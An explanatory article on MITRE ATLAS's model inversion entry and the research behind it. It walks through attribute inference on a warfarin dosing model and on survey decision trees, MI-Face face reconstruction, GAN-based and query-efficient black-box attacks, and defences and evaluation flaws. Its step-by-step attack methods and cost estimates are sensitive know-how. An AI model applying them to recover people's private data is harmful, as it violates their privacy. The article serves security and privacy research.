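# Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001): MITRE ATLAS's Account of Model Inversion

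## What does ATLAS say about inverting an AI model?

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The name stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The ATLAS entry "Invert AI Model" (AML.T0024.001) is three sentences long and covers attacks that use a model's outputs to reconstruct the model's training data.

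The catalogue gives security staff at different organisations shared names for attacks. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank banks such as JPMorganChase and security companies such as CrowdStrike for helping to extend it. They report that MITRE now updates it every month.

In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as Reconnaissance or Exfiltration (stealing information). A technique is a way of pursuing that aim. A sub-technique is a specific version of a technique, and MITRE marks it with an extra number after a dot in its ID. Case studies break particular attacks into steps and attach a technique to each step. MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques when the ATLAS website launched in June 2021. By version 5.5.0, there were 97 techniques and 58 sub-techniques across 16 tactics, according to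 the security software company ThreatConnect.

### The terms behind the entry

A model is a program that has learned from examples, called its training data, how to turn an input into an output. Each example consists of features, the individual pieces of information the model takes in. For a medical model, a feature might be a patient's age or a genetic marker, and for a face recogniser, the features are the brightness values of pixels.

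After training a model, its owner often keeps it on a server and lets customers use it through an inference API, an interface that accepts an input and returns the model's output. APIs differ in how much they return. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 slide deck for security testers by Pearce and Severi, ranks three possible replies to a picture by their value to an attacker. A label alone ("cat") is good, a label with a number (cat, 999) is better, and numbers for several labels (cat 850, dog 149) are best.

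Those numbers are confidence scores, each giving the model's estimate of how likely a class is. They help an attacker because they can change even when the label doesn't. If someone alters a few pixels and the label stays "cat" while its score drops from 850 to 840, the attacker learns that the change made the model less confident in that label.

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs has black-box access. In its July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the model's architecture, its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its list of classes.

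### The three sentences

MITRE says that a model's training data "could be reconstructed by exploiting the confidence scores" available through an inference API. An adversary who chooses queries strategically can "back out" details of that data, some of which may be private. MITRE adds that the attack could violate people's privacy if it recovers the values of "sensitive features used in the algorithm".

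The first two sentences contain three conditions. The attacker needs access to the inference API, which is easy to meet because MITRE describes such access elsewhere in the file as "legitimate". Paying customers have it, and so does anyone who opens a free account. The API must also return confidence scores, as many services do. Many others don't, and a service that returns only a label such as "cat" falls outside the entry as MITRE worded it, whether or not it is safe.

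The remaining condition, strategic querying, is the vaguest because MITRE does not explain the strategy. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which Microsoft published two years before the ATLAS site opened, is more concrete. It describes a search for the input that the model assigns to the target class with the highest confidence. Pearce and Severi add that the attacker must know something about the target label, a requirement missing from the ATLAS entry. For example, a search for "the face of person 17" needs person 17's label as its target.

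MITRE also treats the impact as conditional. A successful inversion does not necessarily violate anyone's privacy. For example, inverting a model that reads handwritten digits might produce a blurry image of a 7, which would harm nobody. The harm depends on what the features are and whether they concern a person.

"Reconstruct" also covers two different results here. MITRE's third sentence fits attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows most facts about a person uses the model to guess a missing one. The first sounds more like recovering whole records, but what an attacker recovers from an image classifier may be only a typical example of a class. *Model inversion*, a draft from the security-certification body HITRUST, gives the ATLAS wording alongside a definition from NIST, the US standards institute, in which inversion reconstructs representatives of a class and yields data that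 resemble the training data in meaning. Pearce and Severi give the same caution for images. These definitions therefore don't support reading MITRE's first sentence to mean that an attacker recovers exact copies of training records.

### The parent technique and the record's fields

Inversion is one of three sub-techniques of AML.T0024, "Exfiltration via AI Inference API". The others are membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and extraction, which copies the model itself. In its description of the parent technique, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, MITRE describes a broader risk than in the inversion entry, noting that private training data may include personally identifiable information "or other protected data". MITRE does not define "other protected data", but its membership inference entry mentions "protected IP" (intellectual property),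 so the phrase may cover a company's confidential data as well as a patient's.

The July 2026 file holds these fields for the inversion entry:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Created | 13 May 2021 |
| Modified | 27 May 2026 |
| Tactic | Exfiltration (AML.TA0010) |
| Parent technique | AML.T0024 |
| Maturity | Feasible |
| Platforms | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| References | None |

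Model inversion is a slightly awkward fit for the exfiltration tactic. MITRE describes exfiltration as stealing data from a network, typically over a hidden channel the attacker controls. In an inversion attack, the attacker receives only ordinary answers to ordinary-looking queries and reconstructs the data elsewhere, so no file leaves the network.

The entry has the same modification date as its parent technique and both sibling entries, which suggests an update across the catalogue rather than a new review of inversion.

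Maturity is the most useful field for judging the threat. MITRE added it in September 2025, and its *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" requires a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident.

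MITRE rates inversion "Feasible", the lowest of the three levels. The parent technique is rated "Realized", the highest. Among its sub-techniques, extraction is also "Realized", while membership inference is "Feasible" like inversion. The parent's rating is therefore no evidence that anyone has inverted a model in the wild.

The case studies are consistent with the "Feasible" rating. None of the thirteen numbered AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0012 in the site data of March 2022 includes a step that uses inversion. Most of them concern evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input so that a model misjudges it. Inversion is also absent from AML.CS0036 to AML.CS0040 in the July 2026 file, which deal with attacks on chatbots and AI agents. The rating is stronger evidence than this sample of cases, because under MITRE's definitions a recorded inversion by a red team or a criminal would justify a higher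 rating.

MITRE lists three platforms for inversion: predictive AI, which includes classifiers; generative AI, which produces text or images; and agentic AI, which takes actions through other software. Yet the description uses the vocabulary of classifiers throughout. It does not explain how an attacker would query a chatbot to invert it, or what a confidence score would be for a chatbot.

### How the wording changed

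The entry is older than ATLAS. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released a forerunner, the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM and NVIDIA. Microsoft wrote that it and MITRE had vetted the matrix's contents as effective against production systems. That is a stronger claim than MITRE's current rating of inversion, which requires only that the technique has worked in research.

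MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) described "ML Model Inversion" in one sentence, as an attack that could reconstruct training data by exploiting an inference API. The sentence did not mention confidence scores, strategic queries or sensitive features. A note on future defences elsewhere on the page did mention confidence scores, but in connection with model theft.

By March 2022 the entry, which MITRE then called "Invert ML Model", had the same text as today's except that it opened with "Machine learning models" instead of "AI models". The additions therefore date from the seventeen months between the two versions. The record was created within that period, in May 2021, but this does not prove that all three sentences were added that day.

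The description has not changed in substance since then. The July 2026 file has the same three sentences, and so does MITRE's *Invert AI Model*, the entry in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive techniques. Over the same period, ATLAS more than doubled in size and expanded to cover chatbots and agents.

### A probable source

MITRE cites no paper in the entry, so readers can only infer its origin from its wording and from the people associated with the catalogue. The most likely source is *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, a 2015 paper by the computer scientists Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart. The paper extended an attack that Fredrikson and others had introduced shortly before in work on personalised medicine.

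The paper's title matches the most distinctive part of MITRE's first sentence, the exploitation of confidence scores. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart also studied a matching setting, in which models reveal confidence values to anyone who can send prediction queries. They estimated whether respondents to a lifestyle survey had admitted to infidelity, and they recovered recognisable faces using only a person's name and access to the model. The ATLAS entry likewise covers both inferring a sensitive feature and reconstructing an input.

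Will Pearce, who wrote the 2021 slides with Severi, led a red team in Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy ML group and also contributed to ATLAS. MITRE credits Pearce as a reporter of an early case study on the evasion of Proofpoint's email filter. For inversion, Pearce and Severi cite the 2015 paper, name its face attack, MI-Face, as the algorithm to use, and require outputs that include confidence scores. The slides date from the same year as the ATLAS record, so they don't establish which text came first, but they do show that a contributor to the catalogue understood inversion in Fredrikson's terms.

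Microsoft's 2019 guidance may be an intermediate step. In it, Marshall and colleagues write that attackers can recover "the private features used in machine learning models", a phrase close to MITRE's "sensitive features used in the algorithm". Microsoft recommended the guidance to developers when it launched the 2020 matrix. For the search that maximises confidence, however, the guidance cites a membership inference paper by Salem and colleagues. The 2015 inversion paper is next in the bibliography, which suggests a numbering slip.

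In the same guidance, Marshall and colleagues equate inversion with "hill climbing" attacks on biometric systems and cite work on them from 2005 and 2010, so using scores to search for a matching face was evidently not a new idea in 2015. But that older work does not account for MITRE's sentence about sensitive features, whereas Fredrikson's work covers both faces and sensitive features. At least one company has also linked Fredrikson's work to the ATLAS technique. Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, a piece of product documentation, lists MI-Face under AML.T0024, though with the sub-number .000, which belongs to membership inference.

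## How can a model reveal a sensitive fact about a known person?

Attribute inference starts with a person the attacker already knows a good deal about. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the attack under the name "model inversion". The attack targeted a model that calculates doses of warfarin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting.

Warfarin is hard to dose because the right amount can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors normally start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of clinic visits until it is stable. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in the dose people need. Researchers have therefore built models that predict a patient's stable dose from genes, age, body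 size and medical history.

Fredrikson and colleagues used records that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. They trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients to predict the dose as a weighted sum of the features, and held back another 853 patients for testing. The dataset is public in de-identified form, but it stood in for the many medical datasets that researchers keep private while publishing the models trained on them.

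The attacker in the study has the model and wants to learn which variant of one of the two genes a patient carries. The attacker also knows the patient's stable dose, how common each value of each feature is, and how large the model's errors tend to be. In one version of the test, the attacker also knows the patient's age, race, height and weight. In another, the attacker knows everything except the genotype. The dose is the demanding requirement, because a pharmacist or a relative might know it, but a stranger with access to the model probably wouldn't.

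### Running the model backwards

The model goes from genotype to dose, and the attacker wants to go from dose to genotype. Since there are only a few possible genotypes, the attacker can try them all:

1. Fill in the unknown genotype with one possible value, leave the known features as they are, and run the model to get a predicted dose.
2. Compare the prediction with the patient's real dose, and work out how likely the model is to be wrong by that much.
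3. Multiply that likelihood by the genotype's prior, meaning how common it is before anyone consults the model.
4. Repeat for every genotype and keep the one with the highest score.

In symbols, the score of a genotype *v* is

score(*v*) = *p*(*v*) × err(*y*, *f*(*v*, *k*))

where *p*(*v*) is the prior, *k* the known features, *f* the model, *y* the real dose and err the likelihood of the error. For a linear regression, err is a bell curve centred on zero, and its width is the standard deviation of the model's errors. If other features are unknown too, the attacker adds up the scores for all their possible values, weighting each by its own prior.

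In this invented example, a patient takes 3.5 mg a day, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 mg, and there are three possible genotypes. The likelihoods are scaled so that a perfect prediction would get 1.

| Genotype | Prior | Predicted dose | Error | Likelihood of error | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.325 | 0.162 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.35 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.335 | 0.57 |
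| C | 0.15 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.607 | 0.091 | 0.15 |

Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives its posterior probability. B has the highest, even though A is more common, because A would require the model to be off by 1.5 mg. C fits the dose better than A does but has the lowest posterior probability because it is rare.

The model returns only a dose, without a confidence score, and the attacker gets the error curve from a statistic that researchers often publish alongside a regression. The study that introduced model inversion therefore does not fit the first sentence of the ATLAS entry, which requires confidence scores.

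Fredrikson and colleagues proved that this method has the lowest expected error rate for an attacker who knows only the model, its error statistics and how common each feature is on its own. Such an attacker has to treat the features as independent, though real features often aren't. The method also fails when the model discards the relevant information. For example, if a model checks only whether a number is above some threshold, an attacker can learn almost nothing about the exact number from its output.

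For VKORC1, always guessing the most common variant was right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than a regression trained directly to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common variant was already right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the directly trained regression did better, so by this measure the model did not expose that gene.

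### What protection cost the patients

The study then tested a defence. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a training process releases. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's record. A process *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*K*(D₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(D₂) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, while at ε = 5 the limit is about 148 times. Developers meet the limit by adding random noise. Differential privacy is designed to hide whether a person's record was in the data, not directly to prevent someone from guessing that person's genotype. Other researchers had still proposed it for protecting attributes like this, so it was worth trying.

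Fredrikson and colleagues tried five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100. When they added noise to the fitting of the regression, the attack did no better on training patients than on others at values of 1 or less, and at ε = 1 it beat guessing on VKORC1 by only about 5 points. By ε = 20, the noise gave little protection. They also used noise to produce an artificial dataset on which anyone could train a model. This method leaked more about VKORC1 at every setting, with attack accuracy of up to about 63%, so a patient can't judge from ε alone how exposed their genotype is.

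To find out how the noise would affect patients, the researchers simulated a 90-day clinical trial. They drew patients from the 853 they had held back and compared three ways of choosing the first doses: the usual fixed 10 mg, the ordinary genetic model, and a differentially private one. They then used a model of how the body responds to warfarin to estimate each patient's clotting levels, and from these they calculated the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

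At ε of 5 or less, the private models were generally more dangerous than the fixed dose, with a risk of death up to 1.26 times as high. At ε = 20, they began to help patients but protected hardly anyone's genotype. None of the five settings met the ideal Fredrikson described in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, which was no increase in harm to patients and a significant reduction in the attacker's ability to guess genotype.

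### Decision trees and survey answers

A year later, three of the six authors tried the attack on decision trees. A decision tree sorts people using a series of questions, and each route from the first question to a final answer is a path. For their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues used two trees that customers had published on BigML, a machine-learning service. BigML let owners offer either black-box or white-box access to a tree. The white-box version, which others could download, included the number of training examples that had followed each path.

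One tree was trained on a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The researchers had 332 usable rows and tried to infer the answer about cheating. The other tree was trained on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American life, where they had 16,127 rows and tried to infer whether people had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

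The black-box attack used the warfarin algorithm with one change. Because a decision tree returns a category, the researchers replaced the bell curve with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true answer. The attack needed at most four queries per person.

In the results below, precision is the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of people who had answered "yes" whom the attacker correctly identified. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

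| Survey | Access | Precision | Recall | "Yes" guesses, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | White-box | 100% | 21.1% | 12 and 0 |
| FiveThirtyEight | Black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% | 12 and 2 |
| General Social Survey | White-box | 100% | 0.7% | about 20 and 0 |
| General Social Survey | Black-box | 38.8% | 1.0% | about 30 and 50 |

The headline result, perfect precision, is real but small. In the steak survey, the whole difference between white-box and black-box access is two wrong guesses. In the larger survey, the white-box attack correctly picked out about twenty people and missed more than 3,000. Its overall accuracy was 80.3%, when always answering "no" would have scored about 80.2%. (The paper prints 82.0% for that baseline, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

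How bad this looks depends on the measure. Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020) argued in *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* that accuracy misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. They proposed other measures, including the G-mean, which combines an attack's success on people whose true answer is "yes" with its success on those whose answer is "no". By that measure, the white-box attack would score about 46% on the steak survey and 8% on the larger one, while a coin flip would score 50%. But an attacker looking for someone to blackmail doesn't need to be right about everybody. A short list with no mistakes is more useful to them than a fair score across 16,127 people, and precision measures how much of that list is correct.

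The path counts explain the gain from white-box access. Suppose that someone's known answers leave two paths open, one if she has cheated and one if she hasn't, and that nine training respondents followed the first path and one the second. Nine of the ten people who match her so far had cheated, whatever the rate in the whole survey. The attacker thus learns which combinations of features actually occurred together, which the black-box attack has to do without. (The formula in the paper runs both of its sums over the same full set of paths, and read literally it cancels down to the prior. It makes sense if the lower sum covers every path open to a given answer and the upper sum only those that also fit the person's known features.)

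Small counts are especially revealing. If the attacker knows that a person was in the survey, only one path fits that person, and only one respondent followed it, then that respondent is the person.

Fredrikson and colleagues also found a simple countermeasure. They changed the training procedure to control how early the tree could test the sensitive feature, then trained trees on 100 random samples of the steak survey for each of twelve positions. Testing the answer about cheating first gave the best classification accuracy and left the attack only 1% more accurate than the baseline guess. The attack also tended to fail when the feature came very late, because many branches then never tested it. The researchers didn't explain why the attack failed when the feature came first. They evaluated the countermeasure on one small survey, against only their own attack, and left open whether an attacker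 could adapt.

### Does the attack expose the training data or the population?

Even if all these guesses are right, the model may not have leaked anything about the people it learned from. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with smoking in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can conclude that his risk is raised. Mr. S took no part in the studies, which ended before he was born. They wrote that to call this a breach of his privacy is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

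They were defending the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy, but the argument applies equally to warfarin. If VKORC1 affects everyone's dose, then anyone who knows a patient's dose can make a decent guess at the patient's VKORC1 variant, whether or not that patient's record was in the training data. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made a similar argument in a 2016 blog post, which OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists as a response to inference attacks on machine learning.

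Running the attack on people who weren't in the training data can test the objection. If the attack only exploits a pattern in the population, it should work equally well on them. In the warfarin study, the attack on VKORC1 was 3 percentage points more accurate for training patients than for the others, and a gap persisted when the researchers split the data in other ways, so the model did leak some information about individuals. But the attack beat guessing by about 22 points on the training patients, so roughly 19 of those points were available against people outside the training data. Most of the attack's advantage therefore came from a pattern in the population.

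The decision trees, by contrast, seem to reveal information about the specific people they were trained on. Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 new trees on random halves of each dataset and ran the attack on people in both halves. The attack's precision was as much as 70% higher, and its recall as much as 20% higher, for people in the training half. A population pattern would be hard put to explain this difference. More likely, a tree can fit a few hundred survey respondents so closely that some of its paths describe only one or two of them.

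Two of the same researchers, with Samuel Yeom, later examined how leakage depends on overfitting, a model's tendency to learn the quirks of its training examples along with the general pattern (Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha, 2017). They measured an attacker's advantage as the gap in the attack's accuracy between people inside and outside the training data.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks with imputation, the statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the values that are present. Imputation requires data on similar people but no access to the model under attack. If it does as well as the attack, the attacker has learned nothing new from the model. This is a tougher and much fairer test than guessing the most common value, because it allows the person without the model to use what they know. For a person's race in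 US census data, for example, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and the best black-box attack 83%.

They then asked how many of the 100 people the attacker is surest about really have the sensitive trait, which is closer to what a real attacker would want to know. One of their models was a neural network trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which operation a patient had undergone. The attacker wanted to pick out Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of the records. The columns show how many other patients' complete records the attacker could learn from.

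| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack plus imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack plus imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The black-box attack alone scored 28%, the same as picking patients at random. A new white-box attack searched the network for the ten neurons (small computing units) whose activity best tracked Hispanic ethnicity and used them to detect it. It gave no significant advantage to an attacker with plenty of data, but it greatly helped one with little data. With 500 census records to learn from, imputation identified Asian people with 25% precision, while the white-box attack reached 82%.

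Even so, the leak came from what the network had learned about the population. Jayaraman and Evans found about 39 Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack identified but imputation missed, removed them from the training data and retrained the network. The attack still identified about 23 of them. Differential privacy at ε = 1 cut the network's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, but the white-box attack worked about as well as before, and equally well on people inside and outside the training data.

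That seems to contradict the warfarin study, where the attack did little better than guessing at ε = 1. A likely reason is that the warfarin dataset was smaller. Hiding one patient among 2,644 took enough noise to damage the link between genes and dose, which is also why the simulated patients were harmed. With 50,000 records, the noise could hide any one patient and still preserve the correlation with ethnicity.

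Jayaraman and Evans concluded that earlier attacks, including the 2014 one, seem to learn nothing from a model that an attacker couldn't learn without it. They didn't run the 2014 attack, relying instead on a later attack by Mehnaz and colleagues that had outperformed it. They tested neural networks, so their finding doesn't refute the 2015 result on decision trees. A small tree published with exact counts can expose the people in its training data. An attacker who can only query a model trained on tens of thousands of records will mostly learn what a well-informed statistician already knew.

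Whether the second case counts as a privacy problem depends on who else knows the pattern. If it is public, as with smoking and cancer, releasing the model changes little. But a hospital's data may contain patterns that nobody outside the hospital could otherwise find, and the model gives an attacker something new to use against anyone who fits them. Jayaraman and Evans point out that the source of the inference makes no difference to the person it concerns. The source does affect what that person can do about it. People can refuse to contribute their own records to keep them from leaking, but refusing doesn't protect them from a pattern learned from everybody else. Only the model's owner can reduce that risk, by restricting access to the model or limiting what it discloses.

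## How can confidence scores be turned into a picture of a face?

Attribute inference can try every possible value, but there are far too many possible photographs to try them all. The face pictures in Fredrikson and colleagues' 2015 paper have about 10,304 pixels each, and a pixel's brightness can be any number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Even if every pixel had to be pure black or white, there would be 2^10,304 possible pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

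They therefore replaced guessing with a search. In a face recogniser each class is a person, so an attacker who knows the target's name can start with any picture and keep changing it to raise the confidence score for that name.

### The MI-Face algorithm

The algorithm, MI-Face, gives every picture *x* a cost:

cost(*x*) = 1 − confidence that *x* shows the target

If the recogniser is 3% confident that a picture shows the target, the cost is 0.97. At 90% confidence, the cost is 0.10. (The full formula has an extra term for anything else the attacker knows, such as what a blurred photograph of the target looks like. In the main experiment this term was zero.) The search for a low cost goes as follows:

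1. Start with a blank picture, in which every pixel is 0.
2. Work out the gradient, meaning how much the cost would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Change all the pixels at once in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The size of the change is 0.1 times the gradient.
4. Clean up the picture if necessary.
5. Repeat until progress stalls, the cost passes a threshold or 5,000 steps have gone by, then return the picture with the lowest cost.

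In the paper's pseudocode, progress has stalled when the latest cost is at least as high as every one of the previous 100.

The paper gives the threshold test in two opposite forms. The search stops when the cost is 0.99 or less in the pseudocode, but 0.99 or more in the text. Neither makes obvious sense. The first would end the search once confidence reached 1%, a level that even a blank picture might produce when there are only 40 people to choose from. The second would end it whenever confidence was 1% or lower, which could happen at the very start. Perhaps the researchers meant a confidence of 99%, which is a cost of 0.01, but that is a guess.

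### Could people recognise the faces?

Fredrikson and colleagues tried MI-Face on three recognisers. They used 400 black-and-white pictures from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge, ten of each of 40 people. They trained each recogniser on seven pictures of each person and held back the other three. The recognisers differ in their hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the input and the output.

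| Model | Hidden layers | Recognition errors | Attack time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | None | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | One, with 3,000 units | 4.2% | 1,299 seconds | 3,096 |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | Two, with 1,000 and 300 units | 3.3% | 693 seconds | 4,729 |

These are averages for an attacker with white-box access, who can calculate the gradient directly from the model's formula. Only the autoencoder needed the clean-up step. Its first layer compresses a picture into a shorter code, and the attack searched among these codes instead of pixels. At each step, the attack turned the code back into a picture, removed noise, sharpened the result and compressed it again.

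To test whether the reconstructed faces were recognizable, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a reconstructed face beside five real ones and either picked the match or answered "not present". The target was among the five in 80% of the tasks. A random guess among the six answers would be right about 17% of the time.

For the softmax model, workers were right 75% of the time overall, and they identified the target up to 87% of the time when the target was present. They did worse on the other two models, though still at least twice as well as guessing. The attack recovered only faint outlines of a face from the perceptron and a blur from the autoencoder, although both recognised faces more accurately than the softmax model.

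Skilled workers came close to 95% on the softmax faces, but the researchers defined skilled workers as those who had completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% of them right. Selecting workers for their accuracy is bound to raise the score, so the lower figures are a better guide. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers picked the wrong faces at random. A beard or a pair of glasses might have been enough to rule some of them out.

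### What the attack costs through an API

An attacker with only black-box access has to estimate the gradient. They can brighten one pixel slightly, send the picture to the API, see how the score moves, and then do the same for the next pixel. This takes about two calls per pixel, and each call to the larger models took about 70 milliseconds:

2 × 10,304 × 0.07 seconds ≈ 1,443 seconds, or 24 minutes

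That covers a single step. About 3,100 steps for the perceptron would take 52 days, and about 4,700 for the autoencoder would take 79. These estimates agree with the 50 to 80 days Fredrikson and colleagues report.

The black-box attack on the softmax model took about a minute, and its pictures looked identical to the white-box ones. Of the three face attacks, it was the only practical one for the attacker in the ATLAS entry. Its 5.6 steps need roughly 115,000 calls, which would take over two hours at 70 milliseconds each, so calls to this model must have been much faster.

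An API can defend against gradient estimation by rounding its confidence scores. A small change to one pixel barely changes the score, so the rounded score usually stays the same and the attacker can't tell which way to change the pixel. When the researchers tested this on the softmax model, rounding to the nearest 0.05 prevented the attack from producing a recognisable face, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 prevented it from producing any image. Many customers would hardly notice if a score of 0.87 were rounded to 0.85.

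However, the researchers did not test attacks adapted to rounding. An attacker could try larger changes that affect many pixels at once, and later attacks need only labels.

### A typical face or a real photograph?

MI-Face searches for an input that raises the model's score for a class. Its cost function doesn't refer to any training picture, so the search produces an input typical of the class. The result looks like a particular man if the class consists of seven photographs of him, but a class such as "smoker" would produce a mix of many people's features that identifies none of them.

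*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes "recovery", which finds a representative picture of a person, from "reconstruction", which rebuilds one particular input. MI-Face performs recovery, although its inventors called it reconstruction. The Mechanical Turk test also measured recovery, since the workers had to match the target with a photograph that the researchers had held back from training.

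Recovering an actual training picture from a classifier requires a different attack, which Haim and colleagues introduced in 2022. It needs white-box access because it works from the model's parameters, or weights. Under certain conditions, a network that has trained for long enough ends up with weights that are a sum of contributions from individual training examples. The attacker searches for a set of pictures whose contributions add up to the network's weights.

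But other pictures can add up to the same weights. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that one training example can often be swapped for two altered versions, one on either side of it, without changing the sum. Two similar examples can also merge into one. If the training data leave some directions in the space of possible pictures unused, infinitely many false training sets fit the weights of a two-layer network, some arbitrarily far from the real set.

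Prior knowledge can help the attacker overcome this, and very little may be enough. Refael and colleagues trained networks on small colour photographs after shifting every brightness value by an amount the attacker didn't know. With a shift of 0.5, the attack captured vague characteristics of a few training pictures, and with a shift of 5 it failed entirely. Normally, though, anyone attacking an image model knows that brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the proof offers little reassurance to an owner who hasn't hidden the scale. Refael and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might be able to work out a hidden scale from the model itself.

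### Searching only among plausible faces

MI-Face does badly on deep networks that recognise large colour photographs because its search can change any pixel, according to Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and real photographs occupy a tiny region among them. The search soon leaves that region and finds patterns that score highly but don't look like a person.

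In 2020 Zhang and colleagues got round this by restricting the search to pictures that look like faces. The attacker first collects public photographs of other people and uses them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). One half of a GAN, the generator *G*, turns a list of numbers *z* into a picture. The other half learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. The attacker then leaves the pixels alone and searches for the list *z* that minimises

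classification loss(*G*(*z*), target) + λ × realism penalty

The classification loss is low when the target model assigns the picture to the right person, and λ sets how much realism matters. The list contains far fewer numbers than a picture does. One recent attack used 512.

Researchers have since improved both the generator and the search. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion*, Wang and Kurz at Apple trained a generator guided by several models that had all been trained on the same people, and got clearer results than with one model.

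Peng and colleagues found that the gradients that steer such a search were mostly noise, pointing towards other plausible faces only slightly more than a random direction would. To reduce the noise, they made 50 copies of the current picture, cropped, flipped or rotated each one slightly, and averaged the gradients. They added this step to PPA, a strong white-box attack from 2022, and ran it against ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The success rate rose from 81.51% to 93.76% on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people, and from 86.08% to 91.32% on CelebA, another face collection. The attack took about 1.6 times as long.

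Black-box attacks now need far fewer queries too. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted about 80,000 queries per target for one earlier attack and 120,000 for the first target of another. Their own attack, SMILE, needs 3,500. It sends 2,500 generated faces to the target model and uses the outputs to train a local imitation. The attacker can then run a white-box attack on the imitation, which takes no queries, and use the remaining 1,000 to refine the result on the real model.

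Li and colleagues put the price of a commercial face recognition call at $0.001 or more. At $0.001 per call, SMILE would cost about $3.50 for one person, and the 64 million calls that MI-Face needed for the perceptron would cost $64,000. Against a recogniser trained on 8,631 people, SMILE succeeded up to 74% of the time, compared with 63% and 45% for the two earlier black-box attacks.

The attacker can also sometimes work without a score attached to a name. Some face systems report only how similar two faces are, and *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes attacks that search for the picture with the highest similarity.

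### How often do the pictures show the right person?

A generator makes convincing faces whether or not they resemble the target person, so a realistic picture doesn't show that an attack worked. Since 2020 most researchers have scored attacks with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target model. An attack counts as a success if the second classifier also classifies the picture as the target person. The success rates above for PPA and SMILE come from this kind of test.

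Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that the test's results are badly inflated. Two classifiers trained for the same task on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes, so a picture that fools one often fools the other. Li and colleagues had also noticed that their second classifier gave high confidence scores to some seriously distorted faces from a rival attack.

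Ho and colleagues replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that handles both images and text. They showed it each generated picture beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they were the same person. They covered 27 combinations of attack, model and data, including these:

| Attack | Private data | Generator's training pictures | Standard score | Gemini's score |
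|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | Public photographs of faces | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | Faces from artworks | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
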